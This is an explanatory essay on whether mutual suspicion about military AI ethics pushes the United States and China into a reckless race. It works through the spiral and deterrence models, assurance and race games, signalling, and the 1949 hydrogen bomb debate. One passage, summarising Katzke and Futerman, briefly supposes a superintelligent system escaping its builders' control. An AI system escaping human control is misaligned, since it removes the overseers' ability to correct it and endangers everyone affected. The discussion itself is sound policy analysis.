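# Mutual suspicion about military AI ethics as a cause of racing between the United States and China

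## How suspicion of a rival's ethics could speed deployment: two models

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work that soldiers and analysts used to do, such as picking out targets in drone footage, steering submarines or advising a commander on what to strike. The United States and China lead its development. Officials in each country say that the other may use it without ethical limits, and conclude that their own country cannot hold back because the other will not.

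If enough people in both governments act on that belief, both militaries could end up with carelessly built weapons, even if each would rather build them carefully. But if the belief is true of one of them, the other would be foolish to ignore it. Scholars of international politics have argued over a more general form of this problem since the early Cold War. Their debate produced the spiral model and the deterrence model, which give opposite advice.

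Ethical limits are rules that a military accepts on its own AI, such as human judgment over the use of force, testing before use, or protection of civilians. A race is a series of moves in which each side fields weapons sooner because it expects the other to. Deployment is reckless when a state fields a system before its testing, reliability or human control is adequate by that state's own standards. Using each state's own standards avoids having to settle whose are right. A government can race without being reckless by paying for more engineers and test ranges. Recklessness can also have purely domestic causes, such as pressure from a minister who wants results when a contractor is late.

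Suspicion about a rival's ethics differs from suspicion about its capability or territorial aims. An American planner could think Chinese targeting software mediocre and still expect Chinese commanders to use it with no human check. A Chinese planner could believe that the United States wants no new territory and still expect US forces, once at war, to let machines choose whom to kill. The evidence also differs, since satellite photographs help to count drones but show very little about whether a person approves each strike. Still, suspicion about ethics depends on the other suspicions, because a government certain that its rival would never fight it could ignore the rival's ethics.

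### Three routes from the belief to speed

The fear of being outpaced is the belief that an unscrupulous rival will skip safeguards and so field weapons sooner. Suppose both sides are writing a program that lets drones keep attacking after the enemy jams the link to their operators. One side wants a year of trials to learn how often the program mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, but its officers expect the other side to skip the trials. The American political scientist Robert Jervis described this pressure in general terms in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), arguing that when a quick attack can decide a war, a state cannot wait for unambiguous evidence that its rival is building new weapons. The pressure is stronger for states with a smaller margin of safety. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait for a troublemaker on the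 Continent to reveal his intentions before acting. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then.

This fear assumes that safeguards take time and give no advantage in battle, which is often only partly true. Some safeguards do only slow deployment, but a trial in which drones attack their own side's vehicles has exposed a fault, not delayed a working weapon.

Planners who think a rival is unscrupulous expect it to do worse things with an advantage, so they fear its victory more. If they expect the enemy to run occupied cities by automated surveillance and let software choose whom to detain, they may accept a target-recognition system with an error rate they would refuse in a war against a milder opponent. In Jervis's account, a state that trusts a rival and is exploited may ultimately lose its sovereignty. He argues that this loss is less serious when the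 two states have compatible ideologies or a common culture, and gives this as a reason why extreme differences in values make international conflict worse. Higher stakes can also be a reason for caution, because a poorly tested warning system may mistake an exercise for an attack and bring on the war the planners fear losing.

The fear of cheating is the belief that an unscrupulous rival would break any agreement, so restraint would gain nothing. Suppose two governments agree that a person must approve every strike. If a drone can already choose its own targets, the approval is a step in its software, and a technician could remove it with an update that no foreign inspector would see. A government that expects this has little reason to keep the step in its own drones. Jervis argued that inspection cannot guarantee the other side's future intentions but can relieve present worries and give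 warning. He also argued that cooperation is easiest when a state would lose little if the other cheated and both would lose a great deal if cooperation collapsed. On that view, the damage from cheating matters as well as its likelihood, and arms controllers could usefully start with the weapons on which a cheat would gain least.

All three fears can make it hard to see that mutual restraint is an option. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither built, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. The argument "they will not hold back, so we cannot" leaves out the same case.

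### The security dilemma

That railway contest could happen without either side wanting a war. John Herz named this predicament the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that groups living side by side with no authority over them must each worry about attack. When one state gathers power to protect itself, others become less secure and arm in turn, which starts a vicious circle.

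Jervis contrasts relations between states with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid other states' coasts and stop their trade. Good faith does not solve the problem, because leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors. Ethical limits on AI are especially vulnerable to this, since one administration can write a policy on human control of weapons and the next can withdraw it.

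Jervis singled out two conditions that make the dilemma much worse. The first is that offence has the advantage, meaning that destroying the other's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. Waiting is then dangerous, and states that would be content with existing borders behave like aggressors. He compares them to a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to hold a weapon. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera adds that states in such periods negotiate less readily and keep their defence policy more secret, which makes it harder to learn what limits a rival observes. Glaser (1992) also points out in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that the greater the advantage of offence, the more a state's security suffers if the other side cheats on an agreement.

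Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, European governments thought that whoever struck first would win quickly, and that belief helped bring on the war before trenches and machine guns proved it wrong. Nobody has established whether AI favors offense or defense. Jervis could not answer that question for the tanks and anti-tank missiles of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, even with the evidence from finished battles to study. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) argues that the uncertainty is itself dangerous, because it is enough for strategists to suspect that a rival might use AI in some unexpected way, as Germany used tanks and aircraft in 1939 and 1940.

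The second condition is that offensive and defensive weapons look alike, which makes every purchase ambiguous. When they look different, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy offensive weapons. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds. In the safest, defence has the advantage and the weapons are easy to tell apart. He called the opposite case, in which offence has the advantage and the weapons look alike, "doubly dangerous", and thought that Europe before the First World War came close to it.

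Software makes this second condition worse. Jervis identified defensive weapons by their physical limits, such as a fort's inability to advance or a short-range fighter's inability to reach deep into enemy territory. Meserole observes that AI is an enabling technology that engineers build into tanks, artillery, aircraft, submarines, command centres and supply systems. The same ship-recognition program could guide the missiles of a coastal battery or an invasion fleet. Software also reduces warning time. Jervis expected warning because an aggressor would almost always need a long time to acquire offensive weapons and could hardly hide the effort, but a new version of a program can reach a thousand drones already in the field.

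Ethical limits are even harder to see. A drone that waits for a human decision may be physically identical to one that does not. Meserole suggests that militaries reduce uncertainty by demonstrating new tactics in public, and cites a Chinese naval test of more than 50 drones as an example. Foreign officers can learn something from such a display about what the drones can do, but not how many hours of testing came before or who had the authority to call the drones off. The display therefore eases suspicion about capability but not about ethics.

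### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis contrasted the spiral model and the deterrence model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Both describe how one government's attempt to improve another's behaviour makes that behaviour worse. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* lays out the steps.

In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants security. One state feels threatened, so it punishes or threatens the other and expects it to back down. The other is frightened or angry, so it arms and perhaps widens its aims. The first state concludes that its punishment was too mild and increases it. This can bring two countries with only minor differences to the edge of war. In military AI, the threat might be an announcement that autonomous weapons will enter service ahead of schedule. The rival's generals, who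 had been defending their test programme against impatient colleagues, then lose the argument. According to the model, if the first state had shown restraint, the rival would have felt safer and could have slowed down too.

The deterrence model assumes that the rival is an aggressor and knows it. When one state makes a concession to satisfy the other, the other decides that its threats worked and asks for more. When the first state finally stands firm, the other no longer believes it and goes too far, which leads to war. Under this model, restraint makes attack more likely and firmness is safer. A military that publicly insists on a human decision in every strike, whatever its rival does, reveals a delay that the rival can exploit and a reluctance that the rival will remember in the next dispute.

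According to Glaser, anyone who holds this view must accept that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, knows the defender is peaceful, takes any concession as a sign of weakness, and treats weakness in one dispute as weakness in all of them. Glaser warns readers not to confuse this view with deterrence theory in general, which doesn't depend on these assumptions. Someone can think that threats sometimes prevent wars without believing that any particular rival is this kind of aggressor.

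The wrong remedy does harm because the rival interprets it as confirming what it already believes. A frightened government that is threatened concludes that it was right to be afraid, while concessions convince a predatory government that its victim is weak. British leaders made the second mistake in the 1930s, when they followed a policy that would have suited a Germany that wanted only fair treatment. Jervis writes that they were disposed to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances because they thought misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War.

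The opposite mistake often arises because leaders take their own peaceful intent to be obvious. They reason that if the other side knows they are harmless, it must be arming out of aggression rather than fear. Jervis illustrates this with a 1949 exchange in the United States Senate over the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation complaining of the treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Neither man considered that the Soviet government might be worried even if it was not planning an attack. According to the MIT handout, leaders also underrate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this.

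The habit should be especially strong on questions of ethics. An American officer has sat through legal reviews and seen weapons fail their tests, so he knows his own service's scruples firsthand, but he sees the Chinese military's only from the outside. The reverse is true of a Chinese officer. Each can sincerely conclude that the other's complaints about machine killing are propaganda.

Scholars disagree about how far such suspicion can be overcome. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) reports that the British historian Herbert Butterfield, who described the dilemma at about the same time as Herz, saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome it. Jervis was less pessimistic. He reported that by the 1970s, 36 percent of American military officers thought Soviet motives were primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, the officers had been divided over whether the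 Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. Opinions about a rival do change, though the officers who saw Soviet motives as primarily defensive were still a minority.

Better understanding might not be enough. The MIT handout puts misperception at the centre of the spiral, whereas Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), treats the security dilemma as the spiral model's rational foundation. Two governments that are uncertain of each other can frighten each other into arming even if neither makes a mistake. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself, and separates several kinds with different causes and cures. Talks between officers might do some good if the trouble between Washington and Beijing is misreading, but if it is uncertainty about each other's software, which neither can inspect, some means of checking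 will help more.

### A rival that is both greedy and afraid

The spiral and deterrence models treat the rival as either frightened or predatory, but Glaser separates the two traits. He calls a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, and a greedy state may or may not also feel insecure. The spiral model covers the insecure state that is not greedy, and the deterrence model covers the greedy state that feels secure. Glaser thinks the most important type to add is the state that is both greedy and insecure.

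Threats may restrain a rival that is both greedy and insecure, but they also give it more to fear, and insecure states compromise less and have more reason to launch preventive wars. Reassurance reduces the rival's fear but may encourage its greed. The best policy is therefore to be firm in ways that threaten the rival as little as possible. This is a strong objection to offensive doctrines, although Glaser does not rule them out. Applied to AI, the policy would mean giving priority to systems that are clearly useful for stopping an attack, where such systems can be found, and keeping one's own limits on the rest.

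The mixed case is also plausible. A government can intend to take a disputed island or keep its regional dominance and still honestly fear what the other side's machines will do. The two motives can even share a source. Glaser notes that a government that is bad at evaluating its own conduct may justify greedy policies as self-defence and come to believe the justification.

He also attributes part of the effect to the rival's domestic politics. A threat can matter by changing which leaders win, even if it changes no leader's mind. When one country boasts about speed, advocates of speed in the other can quote the boast against colleagues who want another year of trials.

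### Telling the models apart

*Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) lists signs that fear is driving both sides, which can help show which model fits a real case. Each side would be preoccupied with defending itself, would regret the conflict, and would look for ways to reduce it or at least be open to them. Each would hold back from conciliation because it worried about seeming weak, and would suspect the other's friendly gestures of being tricks. Neither would seize a chance to expand unless it thought its own safety required it. The deterrence model instead predicts a rival who takes low-risk openings and answers concessions with new demands. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American reporter to expect this of his own government.

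A state's conduct alone seldom reveals its motive, because hope of gain and fear of loss can lead to the same hostile act. Even the motive for a single act can look different depending on how far back one traces it. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly, it seems, to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which looks offensive. But his reasons for caring about Berlin included propping up East Germany and keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which look defensive. Glaser therefore argues that to discredit the spiral model, one must show that a government wanted war for reasons other than insecurity.

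Both models miss the possibility of what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma. In such a dilemma, both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but technology, shifting power or their own high demands for security put safety out of reach. Reassurance would then fail even though neither side was greedy.

The spiral model, in which fear of an unscrupulous rival drives recklessness, predicts that officials will cut tests or loosen human control only on the military AI systems where they expect the rival to move quickly. It also predicts that their internal papers will mention the rival at the time of the cut, that they will slow down when they get credible evidence that the rival has slowed, and that they will want inspections that bind both sides equally. It does not explain why a government would treat the rival's restraint as a chance to pull ahead, or drop safeguards on weapons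 no rival is building.

Most of that evidence is in files that neither government will open soon, and even open files may not settle the matter. Jervis (1988) wrote in *War and Misperception* that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war, and that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish afterwards, even with every relevant record available. He added that more than seventy years after 1914, historians still could not be sure whether Britain had judged Germany's intentions correctly.

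## A worked game: how much suspicion starts a race

A simple game can show how much fear would make rushing a government's best choice, even if historians never learn what that government feared. In this game, two states are developing the same kind of AI weapon. Each must choose to restrain or rush before it sees what the other does. A state that restrains keeps its ethical limits and finishes its tests, while a state that rushes fields the weapon recklessly. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, represents how much a state likes each outcome with a number called a payoff. The payoffs below are illustrative.

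| | The rival restrains | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state rushes** | 3 | 1 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, and the worst outcome for each is to hold back while the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either could catch a hare alone.

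Let p be one state's estimate of the chance that its rival will rush. The average payoff from restraint is 4(1 − p) + 0p, or 4 − 4p. The average payoff from rushing is 3(1 − p) + 1p, or 3 − 2p. Restraint does at least as well when 4 − 4p ≥ 3 − 2p, which simplifies to p ≤ 1/2. A state that puts the chance of a rush at 40 percent therefore still does best by keeping its own limits. At 60 percent it does better by rushing, and if both states reason that way, each gets 1 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had shown restraint.

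The fear of being outpaced raises p, and the fear of cheating stops a rival's promises from lowering it. The fear of the rival's victory lowers the payoff for restraint when the rival rushes. If that payoff falls from 0 to −6, restraint yields 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p. Rushing still yields 3 − 2p, so restraint is now at least as good as rushing only if p ≤ 1/8. A suspicion of 20 percent, which was too low to make rushing the better choice before, is now high enough.

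Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, derive a general rule that gives both limits. The limit is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the amount a state gives up by rushing against a rival that restrains, and *b* is the amount it loses by restraining against a rival that rushes. Here *a* is 1 in both cases, while *b* rises from 1 to 7, which lowers the limit from 1/2 to 1/8. Keeping suspicion below the limit makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because two well-meaning states that each expect the other to rush will both rush.

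The figure of −6 also rests on the assumption that a state can avoid defeat by rushing. But the rival may still win if both rush. Lowering the payoff for a mutual rush from 1 to −2 to reflect this raises the limit from 1/8 to 1/5. Lowering it to −5, so that rushing barely improves the odds, returns the limit to 1/2. A rival's victory, however terrible, justifies a rush only to the extent that rushing makes it less likely.

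If we restore the 0 and raise the payoff for rushing alone from 3 to 5, rushing yields 5(1 − p) + p, or 5 − 4p, against 4 − 4p for restraint. Rushing is better by 1 for every value of p. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a government that trusted its rival completely would still rush. Its officials might constantly and sincerely talk about the rival's lack of scruples, but that would not explain why it rushed. The spiral model fits the payoff of 3, while a state with the payoff of 5 behaves like the opportunist in the deterrence model.

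### How a small suspicion spreads

A limit of one half may leave less room for peace than it seems to, because governments differ, neither knows which kind it faces, and each knows that the other is also unsure.

Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of government. One always rushes. The others rush only if p exceeds their limit, and the limits are 5 percent, 15 percent, 25 percent and so on up to 85 percent. Everyone knows this list. Since one kind in ten always rushes, p is at least 10 percent. That exceeds the 5 percent limit, so the most nervous of the remaining kinds rushes too, and p is then at least 20 percent.

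| Share of governments now sure to rush | Lowest limit among the rest | Do those governments join? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Yes |
| 20% | 15% | Yes |
| 30% | 25% | Yes |
| 40% | 35% | Yes |
| 50% | 45% | Yes |
| 60% | 55% | Yes |
| 70% | 65% | Yes |
| 80% | 75% | Yes |
| 90% | 85% | Yes |
| 100% | None left | |

All ten kinds rush without misjudging anything, even though nine of them would have kept their limits if they had been sure the rival would too.

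Next, suppose the kind that always rushes has a share of 4 percent and the other kinds split the remaining 96 percent equally. Now p is 4 percent, which is below the lowest limit, so nobody else joins and the race never starts. At a share of 6 percent, the whole chain runs to the end again, so a difference of two percentage points decides whether everyone races or almost nobody does. A gap further along the chain would also stop the rush. In the original list, if the 35 percent limit were 45 percent instead, the rush would halt at 40 percent.

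The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a stronger version of this. They started from Thomas Schelling's story of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In their model, two governments decide whether to build a new weapon, and each has a private cost of building, which may be financial, political or moral. A government that doesn't build loses an amount d if the other does. A few governments have costs so low that they build whatever the other does.

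Whether the alarm spreads to every government depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. The condition holds if, for every cost c, d times the share of governments with costs no higher than c is at least c. Every government then builds, even if very few would build regardless of what the other side does. Costs spread evenly over a range meet the condition, but costs bunched closely together may not. The alarm cannot spread if everyone knows one side's true preferences.

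In the ten-kind example, a 4 percent share of incurable rushers was harmless because the limits came in steps with gaps between them. Baliga and Sjöström assume a continuous range, so there is always some government only slightly less nervous than the last one that decided to rush. Real officials are unlikely to follow such a chain through hundreds of steps. Still, the result shows that a race can start even when neither government is likely to be an incurable rusher. Leaders in the model race even though they understand the problem perfectly, whereas Jervis attributed spirals partly to leaders who fail to understand them.

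### Talk, and signals that cost something

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two governments exchange messages before deciding. The messages carry no penalty and bind nobody. They see an arms treaty that no court can enforce in the same way. Every government, peaceful or not, wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful, which makes it hard to see how such messages could help. If tough governments announced that they were tough and the rest called themselves doves, the race would still be certain.

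Yet non-binding talk can prevent a race. The most aggressive governments call themselves doves to lull the rival, while peaceful ones do so sincerely. Those in between, which mainly want to match the rival, call themselves hawks because they care most about knowing what the rival will do. If both governments call themselves hawks, they recognise each other and neither builds. If only one does, both build. If both call themselves doves, only an aggressive government builds. If aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost nothing.

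The ten kinds show why this helps. Suppose the governments with limits of 5, 15 and 25 percent have declared themselves hawks. Seven kinds remain among the doves, and one of those always rushes, so a dove faces a rushing dove one time in seven, or about 14 percent. The lowest limit among the other doves is 35 percent, so none of them rushes out of fear. The talk has removed the nervous governments whose fear would have spread to the others, even though the aggressor is still hidden among the doves. It is harder to explain why the nervous governments would speak frankly, and Baliga and Sjöström's proof that they would holds only when aggressors are sufficiently rare.

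Even then, the governments may ignore each other's messages, in which case they race as before. A peaceful government suffers if it believes a hostile one that claims to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler accepted a fleet 35 percent of the size of Britain's without intending to keep to that limit. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, talk does not change the outcome.

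In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that a military build-up should make even a perfectly rational rival more afraid. Restraint can therefore reassure a rival, but only if it gives up something of military value, since an aggressor would also make an empty concession. A costly signal is an act that a state planning to cheat would lose too much by imitating.

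Kydd later worked out how states with almost no trust in each other could begin by cooperating on a smaller matter before a larger one. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the idea in a laboratory and gave simple payoffs for it. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting a cooperative rival, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the rival exploits it. A hostile state gets 2 from exploiting a cooperative rival and 1 from mutual cooperation, and its other payoffs are the same. In a single encounter, a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks the rival is at least 50 percent likely to be benign.

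Suppose each side puts that chance at only 20 percent. Then the first matter will separate the two types if it is worth between 40 and 67 percent as much as the second. If it is worth less, a hostile state will behave well at first to cheat later. If it is worth more, even a benign state will not take the risk. At 10 percent trust, the range narrows to between 20 and 25 percent. Two militaries that distrusted each other that much would have to choose their opening step, perhaps sharing test results for one minor class of drone, more precisely than they probably could.

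In the experiment, subjects built trust best when the first stakes were intermediate, as the theory predicts, but they cooperated much less than expected, and low initial trust did more harm. General staffs may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but a general who misjudged how much to stake at first would be responsible for soldiers' lives, which is unlikely to make him bolder.

### When skipping safety decides the race

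So far, the game has treated a rush as all or nothing and included the danger of accidents only in the payoffs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that danger explicitly. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

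A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Enmity is close to fear of the rival's victory. When µ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting, because skipping every precaution can add only 1 to a team's score.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

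| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters more (µ = 2), enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 2), enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters less (µ = 1), enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters less (µ = 1), enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity and a bigger reward for corner-cutting raise the danger, but ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows it is weak gambles because it will probably lose otherwise. If both teams can see each other's capability, the danger comes from a close contest. The leader cuts its safety until the runner-up gains nothing by cutting further, which leaves a safety level equal to the lead divided by the enmity, e. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing can't tell whether they are weak or nearly tied, so neither situation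 gives them a reason to cut safety. Openness can also reduce the danger. In the bottom row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, full openness is safer than private knowledge.

In these models, whether transparency would calm Washington and Beijing depends on what each learns about the other. In the assurance game, learning that the rival finishes its tests lowers p and helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn about each other's strength instead, and learning that a rival is just behind makes things worse. A foreign inspector who watched a drone trial would probably learn about both testing and strength.

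The model also excludes mistaken suspicion, because each team correctly works out how careful the others will be. It shows how a race between enemies grows dangerous even when they understand each other.

### Recent models of states racing

Since late 2024, several writers have applied this reasoning to governments, mostly to a race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. They reach different conclusions largely because they assume different payoffs for rushing alone.

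In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premise of those who favor racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this prospect would give a rival reason to attack before the project is finished, that such a powerful system would be ruinous if it escaped control, and that even a controlled one would give a few people at home unchecked power. States should therefore prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to, as in the game with the payoff of 3.

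*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite result. In its model, a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Since work on safety slows capability, each state cuts that work to the minimum, whatever it believes about the other. But this measure of security leaves out accidents, so the conclusion nearly follows from the definition. The paper's defence is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, whereas the danger from badly controlled AI lies in the future. Ministers may think this way, but the paper's defence does not show that they are right to.

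Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, rushing causes accidents that lower the rushing state's payoff by 2 points. The payoff for rushing alone falls from 5 to 3, and for a mutual rush from 1 to −1. Rushing now yields 3 − 4p and restraint yields 4 − 4p, so restraint is better by 1 at every level of suspicion. Two officials could agree completely about the rival's ethics and still disagree about whether to rush, because one takes the test engineers' warnings about accidents more seriously.

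*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explores this more fully. Two states each choose to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. A catastrophe may harm a state more than winning safely would benefit it. Four situations result. If the harm is great enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it is small, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. In the fourth, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

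Suspicion matters most in the situation that needs trust, the only one where reassurance alone would make the difference. The lopsided case is relevant to the fear of being outpaced. It gives the side that is ahead a reason, unrelated to its rival's morals, to suspect the lagging rival of cutting corners. The 15 percent risk is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, and nothing comparable exists for most military systems.

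In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI lead to destroy them. They find two obstacles. First, a penalty for breaking a promise may look heavy today but be trivial to a state that has since become overwhelmingly powerful, so an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait, and break its word. Second, governments change, so an honest signal from one administration is weak evidence of what the next will do. However, they argue that a signal only has to bring the adversary's suspicion below the point at which it would act, not remove all doubt. Similarly, in the assurance game with the payoff of −6, a government will hold back if it believes the chance of a rush is under one in eight.

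### Where the simple game may mislead

People within a state may have different payoffs. An official in charge of a weapons programme may have a payoff of 5 while the president has a payoff of 3. Baliga and Sjöström concede that extremists on both sides may want the race, and may start riots or other provocations to frighten the foreign leader into arming. In the United States, companies build the most advanced AI, and foreigners may not distinguish them from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, as part of American state power. If that research is right, a company's haste can raise Beijing's estimate of p even when the Pentagon has done nothing.

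Governments also choose more than once, and one may see what the other has done, which can favor restraint. Suppose that in the first version of the game one state moves first and the rival responds to what it thinks it saw, misreading restraint as a rush one time in ten. Rushing first earns 1, because the rival will rush in reply. Restraining first earns 0.9 × 4(1 − p), where p is now the chance that the rival is a government that always rushes. Restraint is the better choice as long as p is below about 72 percent, compared with 50 percent when neither can see the other's choice.

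Misreading does more damage when the fear of the rival's victory is strong. With the payoff of −6 and one misreading in ten, the limit is 22 percent, which is still better than 1/8. With three misreadings in ten, the limit falls to zero, and a first mover that expects the rival to act on what it sees should rush on the slightest suspicion. The higher error rate may be more realistic, because ethical restrictions are mostly software that foreigners cannot inspect.

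Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute Kydd's conclusion that tragic spirals, in which both states want only security, are probably a small share of real conflicts. Over many rounds, two peaceful states eventually learn to trust each other if both know when one has misread the other. If misreadings are private, a peaceful state that meets hostility cannot tell whether it faces an aggressor or a frightened state that misread its last move. The two may then fall into lasting conflict, even when misreadings are very rare. On this account, telling a rival how its actions looked is useful even if nobody believes the rival's explanation.

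The players also do not know their own payoffs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. The two sides may therefore disagree about who is ahead. A state can be wrong about what it would gain by rushing as well as about its rival's character, and the two errors may reinforce each other.

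Rushing may bring no real benefit. Rendall and colleagues report arguments that espionage would soon erase any lead and that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker, though they add that a false belief in such a lead could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. Suppose an untested weapon gives no advantage over a rival that waits. A state that holds back while its rival rushes then gets 1 instead of 0, the same as if it had also rushed, and restraint is the better choice unless the rival is certain to rush. If testing produces a weapon that works better, the payoff for holding back alone might be 2, and the state should restrain even if it is sure that its rival will not.

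## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–1950

In the autumn of 1949, officials in Washington had to judge how much the United States would lose by holding back alone and how likely the Soviet Union was to rush. On 23 September President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had recently exploded an atomic bomb, which ended the American monopoly. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, urged his colleagues to stay ahead with an intensive effort on "the Super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

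The dispute that followed is the clearest Cold War case in which one side objected to a weapon on ethical grounds and the other replied that the Russians would build it anyway. Both sides wrote down their reasons before Truman decided. They wrote in secret for a handful of officials, so they had less reason to posture than officials who talk to the press about AI.

### The scientists' objection

The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) urged the Commission to study ways of producing more bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, but no member would endorse a high-priority effort on the Super.

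Some of the committee's reasons were technical. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it. Once a design worked, engineers could make the explosion larger by adding cheap deuterium. The committee expected a bomb some hundreds of times as powerful as the existing ones, able to damage hundreds of square miles. Nobody could use such a weapon only against military targets, and the report concluded that using it would take the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had.

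Six members, among them Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed an annex warning that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and urging the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They answered the argument about the Russians by saying that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from having its own, and that if the Soviet Union ever used the weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super. In terms of the earlier game, they denied that the United States would lose much by holding back alone.

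They also hoped that American restraint would set an example. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, found in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for expecting Moscow to follow.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex in stronger moral language. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and argued that no ethics that recognises the dignity of people in an enemy country could justify its use. Yet their policy left more room for bargaining. They wanted the President to tell the world that starting a programme to develop it was wrong, and also to invite other nations to pledge not to build the weapon. America's own commitment would depend on the Soviet answer.

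This pledge needed no inspectors, because any country that wanted a hydrogen bomb would eventually have to test it, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that instruments outside the country would detect the test. If another power built or used the weapon, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs. A pledge of this kind could only work while nobody had the weapon. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints Fermi's 1954 testimony that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born".

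Their proposal was the only one that autumn to address the fear of cheating. It could do so because a nuclear test scatters radioactive debris across borders, while a change to a weapon's software does not.

### The case for building it

The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb, although they agreed on most of the facts. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum that reached Truman on 9 November, all five accepted that Soviet scientists could probably build the weapon about as quickly as American scientists could. They believed that the United States could detect the first Soviet test, and that the Super might not greatly increase America's power to retaliate by 1956. They also thought the weapon might leave the United States more exposed than Russia, because a ship could carry a bomb of any size.

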